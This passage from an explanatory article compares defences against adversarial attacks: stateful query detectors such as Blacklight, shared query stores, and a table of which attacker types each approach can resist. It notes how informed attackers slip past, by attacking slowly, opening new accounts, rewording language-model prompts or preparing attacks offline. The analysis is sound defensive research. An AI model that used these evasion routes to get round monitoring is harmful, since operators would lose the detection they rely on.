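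Deleting old queries limits both problems but helps a patient attacker. Blacklight clears its store every day or two. Its designers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the store to clear whenever necessary. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who has learned to avoid matches and doesn't need to wait. The graph method keeps the suspicious parts of its history in memory and periodically clears its storage, so a very slow attack could still last longer than the records are kept.

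A shared store prevents attackers from avoiding detection by opening new accounts, but it makes mistaken matches between honest users more likely. For example, thousands of people may upload the same news photograph on the same day. When a match is mistaken, rejecting the query does less harm than banning the account, but a system that only rejects queries lets an attacker keep testing the limit.

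It is less clear how to apply any of this to language models. Blacklight leaves text for future work, and an attacker can make the same request in very different words. Anthropic's red-teaming participants made hundreds of thousands of attempts through a monitored service, so their attempts left a record, but recognising rewordings of one idea is harder than recognising near-copies of one image.

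### Which attackers each approach can still resist

How much protection a detector gives depends on what the attacker knows, how many inputs the attack needs, and where the attacker can test them.

| Attacker | Judging each input | Accumulating evidence | Limiting undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a standard attack, unaware of the detector | Often works | Works if the attack lasts long enough | Limits any harm the detector misses |
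| Knows the detector and needs one input | Rarely works | Too late | Works only if one input can do little harm |
| Knows the detector and needs many inputs | Rarely works | Forces the attack to be weaker or shorter | Limits harm that builds up gradually |
| Has to probe the live system | May be defeated after enough attempts | Can detect the search, but an attacker may learn to avoid this | Limits the harm if the search succeeds |
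| Prepares the attack on a copy | Rarely works | Cannot detect the preparation | Limits the harm when the attack begins |

Single-input detectors are useful against attackers who reuse published methods, and they force some informed attackers to alter the image slightly more. An operator who expects a capable attacker shouldn't rely on such a detector alone. Accumulating evidence across inputs gives more protection against informed attackers, because they have to avoid notice throughout the attack or search, but it doesn't protect against someone who can prepare a single harmful input in private, such as the altered image that opens the face-recognition lock.

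Of the three approaches, only limiting undetected harm assumes from the start that the attacker knows the detector. Its protection still depends on something the attacker can't control, such as an independent sensor, a secret signal or a physical limit on what the system can do.
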